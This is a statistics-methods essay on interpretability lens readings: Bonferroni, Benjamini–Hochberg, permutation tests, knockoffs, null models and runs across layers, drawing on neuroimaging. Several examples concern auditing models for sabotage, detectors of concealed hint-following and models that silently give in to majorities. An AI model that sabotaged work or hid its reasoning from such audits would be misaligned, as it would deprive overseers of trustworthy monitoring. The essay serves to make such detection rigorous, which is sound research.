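Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests depend on one another, but it is too strict when they are closely related. If the 25 layers at a position gave identical readings, there would be only 200 different tests, and the correction would still charge for 5,000. A permutation test on the maximum statistic adapts to such dependence. Suppose a researcher has 20 prompts that imply France and 20 that imply other countries, all built from the same template so that their cells line up. The steps are:

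1. In each cell, calculate the difference in the average score of "France" between the two groups and divide it by its standard error.
2. Record the largest result anywhere in the grid.
3. Shuffle the labels "France" and "other" among the 40 prompts, keeping each prompt's grid whole, and record the largest result again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
5. Accept any cell whose original result exceeds 95% of the shuffled maxima.

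Shuffling keeps each grid whole, so it preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. For normally distributed scores, Bonferroni correction over 5,000 cells requires a result about 4.26 standard errors above chance. If the layers were exact copies, the threshold from the shuffled maxima would be about 3.48. The threshold for real models falls between these values, so the permutation test can find effects that Bonferroni misses at the same error rate.

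The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how output matrices develop during training, used 20 shuffles per category for one of its checks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A small number of prompts also limits the p-value. Three prompts of each kind allow only 20 different labellings, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05 however many shuffles are used.

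### Controlling the share of false findings

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests m, and divides it by its place in the order. If a later place gives a smaller result, that smaller result counts instead. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) gives the formula, which in the present notation is:

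adjusted p(i) = the smallest of (m/j) × p(j) over all j ≥ i, or 1 if that is larger

Suppose an auditor chooses ten words before testing a model for sabotage, then compares each word's score at the start of the model's responses with its score in an unmodified model. The p-values below are invented, and the four words not shown have values above 0.2.

| Word | p-value | Bonferroni-adjusted | Benjamini–Hochberg-adjusted |
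|---|---|---|---|
| secretly | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| fraud | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| hidden | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.040 |
| trick | 0.018 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| fake | 0.024 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| bug | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.067 |

At the 5% level, six words pass without correction, five with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Bonferroni. "Fake" passes Benjamini–Hochberg partly because four other words have smaller p-values. The procedure limits the expected share of false findings in the list as a whole, so an auditor who singles out the most alarming of the five words cannot claim a 5% error rate for it.

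*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that Benjamini–Hochberg also requires positive dependence, which roughly means that the tests tend to rise and fall together. Readings at neighbouring layers probably meet this condition. Ranks within a single cell don't, because only one word can hold each place, so one word's rise pushes others down. Testing the raw scores avoids that competition. If doubt remains, the related Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is safer because it is valid under any dependence, but with 5,000 tests it is about nine times as strict.

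The right procedure depends on the claim. Bonferroni suits a few tests named in advance, such as three words at one position. If the claim is that "France" appears somewhere in the grid when the prompt implies it, the permutation test makes better use of the data. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an auditor who wants a list of leads to check by hand and can tolerate a few false ones. An accusation against a particular model needs control of the family-wise error rate, since it could rest entirely on one false reading.

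All three procedures depend on which tests the researcher groups into one family. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, which compares prompting methods for code generation, treats its 252 main comparisons as one family and its other questions as separate ones. Separate families are reasonable when the questions really differ, but a lens researcher who treats each layer as its own family removes most of the correction.

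### First place at any layer and position

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude can think about citrus fruits, or another target, while copying an unrelated sentence. They used a generous rule that counts a trial as a success if the target ranks first at any layer and any position. A ten-token sentence read at 25 layers gives the target 250 chances to rank first. Under the uniform null, a single target word would succeed in 0.25% of trials, and a set of 20 fruit names would succeed in 5%.

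The near-zero rate in trials without an instruction is better evidence against this worry than a formula would be. The researchers scored those trials by the same rule, so the rate includes any hits the search produces by chance. The comparison also accounts for the similarity between layers without anyone having to model it. Its precision depends on the number of trials. For example, no hits in 100 trials would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

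The baseline rules out luck in the search, but it doesn't show that the instruction to concentrate makes the difference. In further trials, the prompt named the target but gave no instruction about it. On the fruit and arithmetic tasks, the target still ranked first on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it raised the rate only modestly. Telling the model not to think about the target gave about the same rate as just naming it. Calling the target irrelevant gave a much lower rate. That drop is better evidence that the model can control what appears in the readings than the large gap between the "focus" trials and the baseline.

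Baselines can also be much higher in other models. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated the test on three open models. They counted a success if the topic ranked in the top five at any layer in a middle band and at any token of the copied sentence.

| Model | Told to focus | Control | Told to suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 38% | 7% | 7% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 77% | 39% | 26% |
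| Huginn-0125 | 28% | 15% | 19% |

A success rate of 38% is strong evidence of an effect in Qwen, but in Ouro the control condition alone reaches 39%. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times in each pass, which may give the search more cells where it can find a hit. The focus instruction still doubles Ouro's success rate. Huginn's gap of 13 percentage points is harder to judge because Wang and Reid stored only the overall rate for each condition, so nobody can run a permutation test on the individual trials.

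### Knockoffs

Another way to control the false discovery rate is to give every candidate a decoy, a method called Model-X knockoffs. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used it to look for features of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few active features from a large learned set.

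Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features at one layer, measured on 4,096 sentences, and generated a knockoff of each. The knockoffs are random variables that imitate the correlations among the real features but contain no further information about the label. A regression then predicted the label from all 1,024 variables. Each real feature received the score

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

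A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are luck. The procedure chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the permitted false discovery rate. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have lost to their knockoffs by that margin, since 12/129 is below 0.1 and 13/129 is above it.

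Failing to pass doesn't show that a feature is noise or a spurious correlation, though Enkhbayar concludes this about the other 75%. A real feature can fail because its signal is weak or because another feature carries the same information. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that match the features' true distribution, but Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, even though sparse features are zero on most inputs. Shuffling the review labels would be a useful check, because the procedure should then select almost nothing.

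A version for lenses would use word scores as the features and would need thousands of labelled prompts, such as coding tasks marked by whether the model sabotaged them. The researcher would have to choose a layer, a position and a few hundred words without looking at the labels. Using the whole vocabulary wouldn't work because each word's score, before normalisation, is a weighted sum of the same few thousand numbers. With 100,000 words, most scores can therefore be calculated exactly from the others. A valid knockoff of such a score would have to be identical to it, so W would be zero. Near-synonyms such as "test" and "testing" cause a milder form of the same problem, so it would be better to group them.

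Even if no feature loses to its knockoff, the ratio is 1 divided by the number selected, so with q = 0.1 the procedure must select at least ten words or none. It could never report that only "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" matter. Knockoffs suit broad claims about content, covering many words and many prompts, but are of little use to an auditor with one suspicious reading.

### Lost power

The usual objection to correction is that it hides real effects, and it can hide many of them. Bennett, Wolford and Miller, in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, simulated an image of 10,000 pixels with a real signal in a quarter of them. Testing each pixel at 0.05 without correction found 80% of the signal. Bonferroni correction found 16%, and controlling the false discovery rate at 5% found 54%.

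They answer that researchers can choose a more lenient limit, such as 10%, as long as they state it. Researchers can also show uncorrected results and mark which ones survive correction. I find this persuasive, because an auditor who reads "eight hits, of which we expect four to be false" can decide whether to follow them up, which uncorrected hits alone wouldn't allow.

Low power is still a serious problem in brain imaging. *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* draws on 63 studies with 52,979 participants. At typical sample sizes, researchers who plan a study from published effect sizes, which are inflated, detect only about half as many effects as they expect. The abstract also reports that measures combining data from across the whole brain can detect effects with fewer than 50 participants, whereas a typical effect at a single location needs more than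 1,000. Lens researchers can likewise combine many cells or words into one score and test it once. That score may still respond to the wrong thing, as the extended word list responded to the opening words of BBH questions.

Some brain imaging statisticians would replace correction with a multilevel model. They estimate the effects at all locations together rather than testing each one separately, and assume the effects follow a bell curve, whose width they estimate from the data. The model pulls each estimate towards the average. Suppose the average effect is zero, each measurement has a standard error of 1, and the measured effect at one location is 4. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2, the model reduces the estimate to 3.2. If their standard deviation is only 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.8, because a measurement that large is then more likely to be mostly noise. Supporters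 argue that this makes a separate correction unnecessary and keeps information that a pass-or-fail threshold discards.

For lenses, a multilevel model could show how an effect varies across layers, words and prompts. But the assumption that effects follow a bell curve is doubtful here. A prompt about champagne might strongly raise "France" in a few dozen cells and leave thousands of others unchanged, whereas brain effects may well be small and widespread. The fitted curve would then be too narrow, and the real effect would be shrunk along with the noise. A curve with heavier tails would help. Even then, the multilevel model estimates the size of effects, and an auditor also needs an error rate to know how often an honest language model would be flagged.

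Strong effects can remain significant even after correction. Gurnee and colleagues told a model either to think or not to think about each of 40 concepts while it copied a sentence. "Damn" reached the top five somewhere in the copied text on 33 of 40 trials (82%) when the model was told not to think about the concept, and on none when it was told to think about it. If the instruction made no difference, the probability that all 33 would occur under the instruction not to think would be one in 2³³, or about one in 8.6 billion. Multiplying by 100,000, as if the researchers had searched the whole vocabulary for a word with such a difference, still gives only about 0.00001, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The calculation doesn't show that the word reflects a reaction to failure, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction itself might produce it.

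Lens researchers can detect weaker effects by running more prompts, whereas brain imaging researchers can seldom collect much more data. To keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect while correcting for 5,000 tests, a researcher needs about four times as many prompts as for a single test. Running them often takes only an afternoon. An auditor with a single transcript of an incident can't add prompts, but can at least report how many cells and words the search covered alongside the reading it found.

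## Null models: what a lens shows when the effect is absent

Corrections for multiple comparisons depend on accurate p-values. The simplest p-value for a lens reading assumes that every word is equally likely to take any rank, which is false for real models. Researchers can get a better p-value from a null model. They alter the model, prompt, labels or word list so that the claimed effect is absent, keep everything else as similar as possible, and then check what the lens shows.

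### The test

Méloux and colleagues describe a test that works for any interpretability method. The researcher first chooses a statistic T, a number that is larger when the evidence is stronger. On the champagne question, T could be the AUC with which the score of "France" separates prompts that imply France from prompts that imply other countries. The researcher runs the method on the real model, then reruns it on B null versions and calculates

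p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real result as one more draw. If the null hypothesis is true, the real result and the B null results are interchangeable, so the chance that the real one is the largest is 1/(B + 1). Without the added 1, a researcher whose result beat all ten null versions would report a p-value of zero.

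Each rerun has to repeat the whole method. If the researcher picked the best of 25 layers in the real model, they must also pick the best of 25 in every null version. Otherwise selection inflates the real result but not the null results it is compared with.

With B = 99 null versions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, however far the real result exceeds the null results. That is low enough for one test but not for many. At the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction over 25 layers requires a p-value of 0.002 or less, which takes at least 499 null versions, and a correction over 5,000 cells takes at least 99,999. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, but with B = 99 no cell passes at the same level unless at least a fifth of them do.

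Comparing only the highest score in the grid, as in the permutation test on the maximum, is usually better. Nineteen null versions are then enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. Researchers can also report how many standard deviations separate the real result from the average null result. This distinguishes a result that narrowly beats every null version from one that beats them all by a wide margin, since both have the same minimum p-value.

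Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies, though the later layers showed an upward trend. A random network still gives "awful" its own vector, and a probe can learn that this vector goes with bad reviews. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

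Their third test kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with. They predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so the trained layers do add geographical information. But much of the information a probe finds there was already in the embeddings of the place names.

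### Choosing a null

Each null removes something different, so the right choice depends on the claim.

| Null | What it destroys | What it keeps | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Everything the model learned | Architecture, prompts, a consistent vector for each token | The reading depends on training |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the layers compute | Learned similarities between single words | The layers add something to the input words |
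| Some layers random | What those layers compute | The other layers' weights | Those layers contribute to the reading |
| Rotated activations | The match between activations and word directions | Lengths of activations and angles between them | The listed words fit the activation better than chance |
| Shuffled labels | The link between prompts and their labels | Every activation and every word's bias | Readings differ between two kinds of prompt |
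| Matched control word | The link between the word and the prompt | Model, prompt and the general tendency of such words to rank high | The prompt raises this word in particular |
| Twin prompt | One detail of the prompt | The rest of the text | The reading depends on that detail |

*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, an online article, applies several of these nulls to distributed alignment search. This method looks for a rotation of the activations under which swapping one part between two inputs changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. On a version of BERT trained for a logic task, the predictions were right 95% of the time. With random weights throughout, accuracy was at most 39%. Randomising layers from the top down reduced accuracy to 68% after the top layer and 55% after the layer under study. With shuffled labels on the trained model, accuracy was 51%.

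The random weights show that the technique needs a trained network, and the shuffled labels show that it can't fit just any algorithm. The method passes both tests, but the comparison is informal. The 95% is the best of three runs, and the article gives one value for each null setting. The gap is far too large for that to matter here, but it would matter if the accuracies were 95% and 90%.

Shuffling labels takes little compute and works for almost any study, but it removes every difference between the two groups of prompts, including irrelevant ones. In the study of evaluation awareness, the opening word of BBH questions almost perfectly predicted the label. A word-list score that depended only on the opening word would therefore have easily passed a shuffled-label test. To rule this out, the researcher could shuffle labels only among prompts with the same opening word.

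Twin prompts deal with such differences more directly. For "panic" in a session about kernel bugs, the twin is a session about the same bug in which the model reports it honestly. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, by Magata and Shimomura, uses a related control on detectors built partly from logit lens readings. These detectors are meant to recognise answers that the documents given to a model don't support. The researchers compare readings taken from the answer alone with readings taken when the prompt also includes the question and documents. If a detector does as well with the answer alone, it can't be checking the answer against the documents.

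### Why a random network repeats its input

A lens can show sensible words even when the layers are random. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the input token's vector remains part of the sum. If the model uses the same matrix for input and output, the logit lens can recover that token.

Suppose every token's vector has length 1, the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, and random layers have added a vector of length 3 in a random direction. The input token's score is about 1. The scores of unrelated tokens come only from the random part and have a standard deviation of 3/√2560, or about 0.06. The highest of 100,000 such scores would be about 0.26, so the input token ranks first. The random part would have to be more than 11 times as long as the input token's vector before an unrelated token would typically outrank it.

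If the embeddings come from the trained model, words similar to the input will also rank high. The lens could show "wine" at the word "champagne" even if no layer had computed anything. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of "fraud" at the word "fake", since the embedding alone might produce it. "France" at the last word of the champagne prompt is harder to explain this way, because that word is "is" and random attention layers would scramble whatever they carried there from "champagne".

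When the input and output matrices are separate and both random, the lens no longer echoes the input word. But each token still has a fixed vector, so "champagne" at the start of a prompt always produces the same arbitrary list. Someone who searched enough tokens could find one whose list happened to look meaningful.

When the null models are random networks, the researcher has to refit the lens on each random network. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' formula, the J-lens matrix replaces all the layers after the one being read, so a matrix fitted on the trained model would describe layers that the random network doesn't have. The random network's token lists would probably be nonsense, and the trained model would look better only because its lens matched. A refitted J-lens still echoes the input token, because each layer adds to its input and the Jacobian from a position to itself is therefore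 the identity matrix plus the effects of the layers. A tuned lens also has to be retrained, with the random network's own final predictions as the target.

Refitting can take a lot of computing time. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda describes fitting a J-lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on only four texts, which took about an hour on eight high-end processors. Ninety-nine refits would take about four days on the same machine. Smaller models take far less time. Méloux and colleagues point out that some other nulls, such as rotations and shuffled labels, need at most one extra forward pass.

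For rotated activations, refitting would be a mistake. A rotation multiplies the activation h by a matrix Q that changes its direction but not its length. If the researcher fitted the J-lens again in the rotated coordinates, its matrix would become JQᵀ, and

JQᵀ(Qh) = Jh

If the lens is refitted after the activations are rotated, it will undo the rotation and give exactly the original lists. The lens has to stay fixed so that the rotated activations no longer match its word directions. Rotation also removes the average activation, which favours common words on every prompt, so "the" would score above this null on nearly any text. Rotating only the part of the activation that differs from the average avoids this problem.

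### Warnings from sparse autoencoders

Research on sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations into features, shows how well a method can appear to work on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked words in new text were examples of the feature.

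In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. A consistent vector for each token was apparently enough for a good score. The randomised networks did worse at smaller sizes, so the problem may grow with model size.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract ideas, while in the random networks, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. The scores did not reflect this difference because an explanation like "responds to the word 'file'" is easy to write and check.

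One reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a LessWrong discussion, accepts the results but attributes them partly to the scoring pipeline. This is a convincing defence of the features, but it also confirms that a high average score is weak evidence of learned ideas. Another reply notes that Anthropic tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023, and found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others.

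Choices in the pipeline also account for most of the variation in such scores, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied stored tests on GPT-2 in which the negative examples usually had more marked words than the positive ones. A simple rule that counted marks, and was given the number in the negative examples, was right 97% of the time without using the explanation, compared with 84% for language models that had read it. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, a rule that wasn't given that number was still right 90% of the time.

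Chen didn't find that the language models followed the counting cue, or that published rankings of features were wrong. Heap and colleagues' scorer wasn't relying on such cues alone, since it would then have done well on their noise control. Chen proposes reporting each score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation and the score for a shuffled explanation. With one scorer on ordinary text, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.33 with the real explanation and 0.01 with a shuffled one.

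In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In their strongest baseline, each feature started in a random direction and training could move it only a limited distance. This baseline came close to ordinary training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and reconstructing activations (0.79 against 0.85), and matched it on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

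These directions are only partly random, because training could move each one until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, a vector of length 1 is 0.8 of the random direction plus 0.6 of a direction that training is free to choose, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Baselines with fully frozen parts did much worse on some measures. They scored about 0.6 on reconstruction and between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing, and with random activation patterns only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. A null model that keeps part of the effect makes a real finding look spurious. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders.

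Lens studies could run into the same trouble if a language model reads the word lists and guesses the concept, because it might guess correctly from words that only repeat or resemble the prompt. Running the same evaluation on a model with random layers and trained embeddings would show how often this happens. Excluding words that are in the prompt, or close in meaning to a word in it, would reduce the problem.

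### Agents that change their answers

*Silent Dissent* uses matched control words to test what a model represents when it gives in to a majority. A model first answers a question such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Several scripted agents then all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answers again. The intermediate word, "Spain", appears nowhere in the conversation. The researchers read the residual stream just before the second answer and calculate

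readout = share of layers with "Spain" in the top 100 − share with a control country in the top 100

The control word for each question comes from another question, chosen at random from those in the same category that the model can answer. In a conversation about countries, for example, the control therefore has the same considerable advantages as any other country name. In the smallest Qwen model, control words reached the top 100 in 2–5% of readings on development data, compared with less than 0.1% expected for a single token if ranks were uniform.

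The researchers chose the layers, the cut-off and the hypotheses on development data and registered them before testing on new questions. The first two columns of results below come from those tests. The last column comes from a control on development data, in which a coordinator ordered the model to state the wrong answer whatever it believed.

| Model | Gave in to the majority | Gave in, own first answer hidden | Ordered to give the wrong answer |
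|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The control country rules out a general tendency for country names to rank high, but it doesn't rule out association. "Sagrada Familia" could bring up "Spain" without the model working out an intermediate step. The last column gives some evidence against this, because the readout was close to zero in three of the four models even though the landmark and the model's first answer were still in the conversation. Association with words in the prompt alone should have raised "Spain" there too.

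Hiding the model's first answer tests whether the lens picks up "Spain" just from "Madrid" earlier in the conversation. With the answer hidden, the readout stayed well above zero in all four models. This supports the claim that models still represent the original country after giving in, at least when they aren't told to ignore the question. It doesn't show that they still believe their first answer.

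The size of the effect depends on the cut-off. With the top 10 words instead of the top 100, the readout for models that gave in with their first answer visible falls to 0.12 for the smallest Qwen and to zero for the others, so someone scanning only the top few words would usually have missed the effect. The researchers had planned to use the top 10, but no layers met their criteria on the development data. They switched to 100 before any test, so the change didn't exploit luck in the test questions.

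### Detecting hidden hints

A comment posted under Nanda's review describes a preregistered test of the J-lens as a detector. The commenter used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes follows a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and had labels for when this happens. On held-out data, the detector scored 0.746, while a baseline that used only word counts, weighted toward rare words, scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the preregistered margin, so the test didn't establish that the lens is better than counting words.

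The commenter also made a twin of each prompt by removing the hint and gave it the original's label. A detector that responds only to hidden hints should do no better than guessing on these twins. The J-lens detector scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this score chance-level and concludes that the lens didn't produce false signs of concealment.

If the scores are AUCs, as is usual for detectors, guessing would score 0.5, which is outside the interval. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.032, so 0.591 is about 2.8 standard errors above guessing, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.005. If the scores were accuracies and 59% of the prompts had the same label, 0.591 would be chance level.

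The twins contain the same questions without the hint, and a model probably follows hints more often when a question is hard. A lens-based detector that responded to difficulty or topic could therefore reach an AUC of 0.591 on the twins, even though they involve no concealment. The right baseline for the score of 0.746 would then be 0.591, not 0.5, and about 37% of the detector's apparent advantage over guessing would come from the question alone.

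The remaining difference of 0.155 is probably real. If both scores have a standard error of 0.032 and are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.046, and 0.155 is more than three times that. The advantage over word counts, 0.056, is little more than one standard error by the same calculation. Comparing scores on the same prompts could be more precise, because some of the error would cancel.

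The detector scored 0.620 with the model's written reasoning removed, compared with 0.59 with random passages of matching length removed. But 0.620 is less than one standard error above its score on the twins, which contain no hint, so the question alone could account for nearly all of the score. This calls into question the commenter's conclusion that the signal survives without the reasoning.

### Weak nulls

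A null model is weak if it removes much more than the claimed effect. Rejecting it shows only that something it removed makes a difference, and with enough data almost any difference becomes statistically significant.

Suppose "people" reaches the top ten in a particular cell on 1% of unrelated prompts, and a researcher finds it there on 3 of 200 prompts about crime. If the null model assumes that every word in a vocabulary of 100,000 is equally likely to take any rank, the expected number is 0.02, and the chance of three or more is about one in 750,000. If it uses the 1% rate from unrelated prompts instead, the expected number is 2, and the chance is about 32%. The result looks like a discovery under the first null only because that null doesn't account for how often "people" reaches the top ten on unrelated prompts.

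*Silent Dissent* predicted that "Spain" would rank higher when the scripted agents named Spain but gave the wrong capital than when they named the wrong country. In Gemma, the difference was 0.56, more than twice the main effect, with an interval far from zero. But only the first set of conversations contained the word "Spain", which is enough to predict the result. The paper therefore calls the test uninformative, even though it supported the hypothesis.

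A null is stronger when it shares more of the ordinary explanations with the real case. For a safety audit, a coding session with an honest model is a stronger null than a random network, and a session with the same bug and an honest report is stronger still. A weak null is worth running first if it is quick to run, because a reading that fails it needs no further testing, but passing it doesn't make up for failing a stronger one. Random directions play a similar role in steering experiments.

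### Uncertainty in the baseline

A baseline is also an estimate, and treating it as exact makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose "secretly" appears on 40 of 200 transcripts (20%) from a suspect model and on 5 of 50 (10%) from an honest one. If the honest rate were known to be exactly 10%, the suspect model's rate would be 4.7 standard errors above it. But 5 appearances in 50 transcripts are compatible with a wide range of true rates. A test that includes the uncertainty in both rates gives a difference of only 1.6 standard errors, which isn't significant.

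Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found this problem in a method for detecting whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The method trains a probe at each layer to tell the suspect questions from a reference set, then subtracts a baseline because the two sets may differ in wording even if the model saw neither. The test shuffled the labels but kept the baseline fixed. When Braun re-estimated the baseline with different random splits of the data, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled-label results.

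Independent errors add as squares, so the corrected result varies more than the null suggests by a factor of

√(1 + 1.30²) ≈ 1.6 to √(1 + 1.56²) ≈ 1.9

Braun had one nominally significant result, with a p-value of 0.0075. Including the uncertainty in the baseline raised it to 0.0745. The baseline correction was necessary because without it the method counted differences in wording as differences in memory, but it added more noise than the test allowed for. This problem did not show up in Braun's simulations because they gave the method better information about the wording than real text does.

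The remedy is to estimate the baseline again in every null run, so that its variation becomes part of the null distribution. Pairing each question with its own control word also works. *Silent Dissent* does this and resamples each question together with its control, so the resulting intervals include the noise in both. But questions with the same intermediate word are not independent. For the smallest Qwen model, the 54 conversations in which it gave in involved only 18 different intermediate words. Resampling those words instead of the conversations widened the interval for the readout of 0.85 from 0.78–0.92 to 0.67–0.92.

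## Persistence across layers, prompts and models

A reading is persistent if it recurs when the layer, prompt or model changes, and each kind of change guards against a different error. A word that appears at ten consecutive layers is more convincing than a word that appears once only to the extent that the ten readings could easily have differed. Similarly, 54 conversations about 18 intermediate words carry less information than 54 conversations about 54 words.

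| What changes | Error it guards against | Error that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | A fluke in one cell | A fluke that the residual stream carries upwards |
| Token position | An oddity of one token | A word that fits the topic of the whole text |
| Wording of the prompt | A quirk of one phrasing | An association that every wording triggers |
| Fitting text | Noise in the lens's matrix | A flaw in the method |
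| Lens type | The bias of one transport map | A bias in the output matrix that the lenses share |
| Model | A quirk of one model's training | An association that models learn from similar text |

### Clusters in brain scans

Brain imaging researchers have long treated agreement between neighbouring voxels as evidence. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that noise is less likely to push two adjacent voxels over a threshold than one. Cluster inference builds on this with two thresholds. The researcher first keeps every voxel with a p-value below a cluster-defining threshold, such as 0.01, and joins those that touch into clusters. The second threshold is a minimum cluster size, which noise alone should reach somewhere in the brain in only 5% of studies. Standard software calculated that size using a formula based on how smooth the noise is.

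Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the formula on real scans. They took scans of 396 healthy people who had done no task in the scanner, and analyzed them as if the people had done one, for example alternating ten seconds of activity with ten seconds of rest. They drew random groups of 20 or 40 people and ran the usual analyses in three popular software packages, almost two million times in all. Any significant difference between two random groups had to be false, so the share of these analyses with at least one significant cluster was the family-wise error rate.

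With a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, the false-positive rate reached 60% instead of the intended 5%. A threshold of 0.001 brought it much closer to 5%. Testing each voxel separately was valid but often too conservative. *Cluster failure* (2016), the published version, extended the work to three million analyses and reached the same conclusions.

The main cause was the formula's assumption that the similarity between two voxels falls off like a bell curve as they get further apart. In real scans it has a much longer tail, so chance produces larger clusters than the formula predicts. The formula also assumed that the noise is equally smooth across the brain, but it is smoother in some parts than in others. A permutation test makes neither assumption, and its error rate was close to 5% when it compared two groups.

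Many researchers had used a rule of thumb instead of the formula, requiring a p-value below 0.001 in at least ten adjacent voxels. Eklund and colleagues found that this rule gave a false cluster in 50–90% of analyses with all but one of the software tools. Requiring a token to stay in the top ten for four consecutive layers is the same type of rule.

The original paper said its results called some 40,000 studies into question, a number that was soon withdrawn. In the NISOx blog post *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols estimated that about 15,000 papers had used corrected cluster inference, and that about 3,500 of those had used the worst threshold. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) gave a later estimate of 2,500 out of 23,000. Not all of those papers are wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better test. Nichols also estimated that another 13,000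 papers had made no correction for multiple comparisons.

Some critics objected that a resting brain is still active, so resting scans aren't proper null data. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that they had also split people who did a real task into two random groups and found the same error rates. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* defends the formula by arguing that it fails only with a low cluster-defining threshold. This is mostly right, although Nichols notes that the error rate at a threshold of 0.001 was still almost always above 5%. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuromaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) reanalyses the task studies that Eklund and colleagues had examined, and finds that most of the clusters originally reported hold up if the aim is to control the false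 discovery rate, so many of the findings were probably real even though the error rates were badly wrong.

### Runs of layers

Neighbouring layers resemble neighbouring voxels because each layer only adds to the vector it receives. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the length of each layer's addition with the length of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. If a layer adds a vector 30% as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new vectors is

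1/√(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96

After three such layers, the cosine with the starting vector is still 0.88. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 95% between some neighbouring later layers, such as layers 23 to 28 of one model. Raw cosines can exaggerate similarity because the average of all the vectors at a layer may be large. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracts that average first and still finds neighbouring layers fairly similar, and more so in larger models.

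In the earlier search for 30 suspicious words, each cell has a 0.003 chance of a hit. If layers were independent, the chance of hits at four given consecutive layers would be 0.003⁴, or about 8 in 100 billion. If each hit instead had a 0.9 chance of continuing at the next layer, the chance would be 0.003 × 0.9³, or about 0.002, which is 27 million times as high.

The researcher also searches the whole grid for runs. The table gives the chance of finding at least one run of the required length somewhere in a grid of 25 layers and 200 positions, assuming positions are independent.

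| Layers in a row required | If layers are independent | If each hit continues with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 87% |
| 2 | 4% | 83% |
| 4 | 1 in 2.8 million | 74% |
| 10 | practically zero | 44% |
| 25 | practically zero | 5% |

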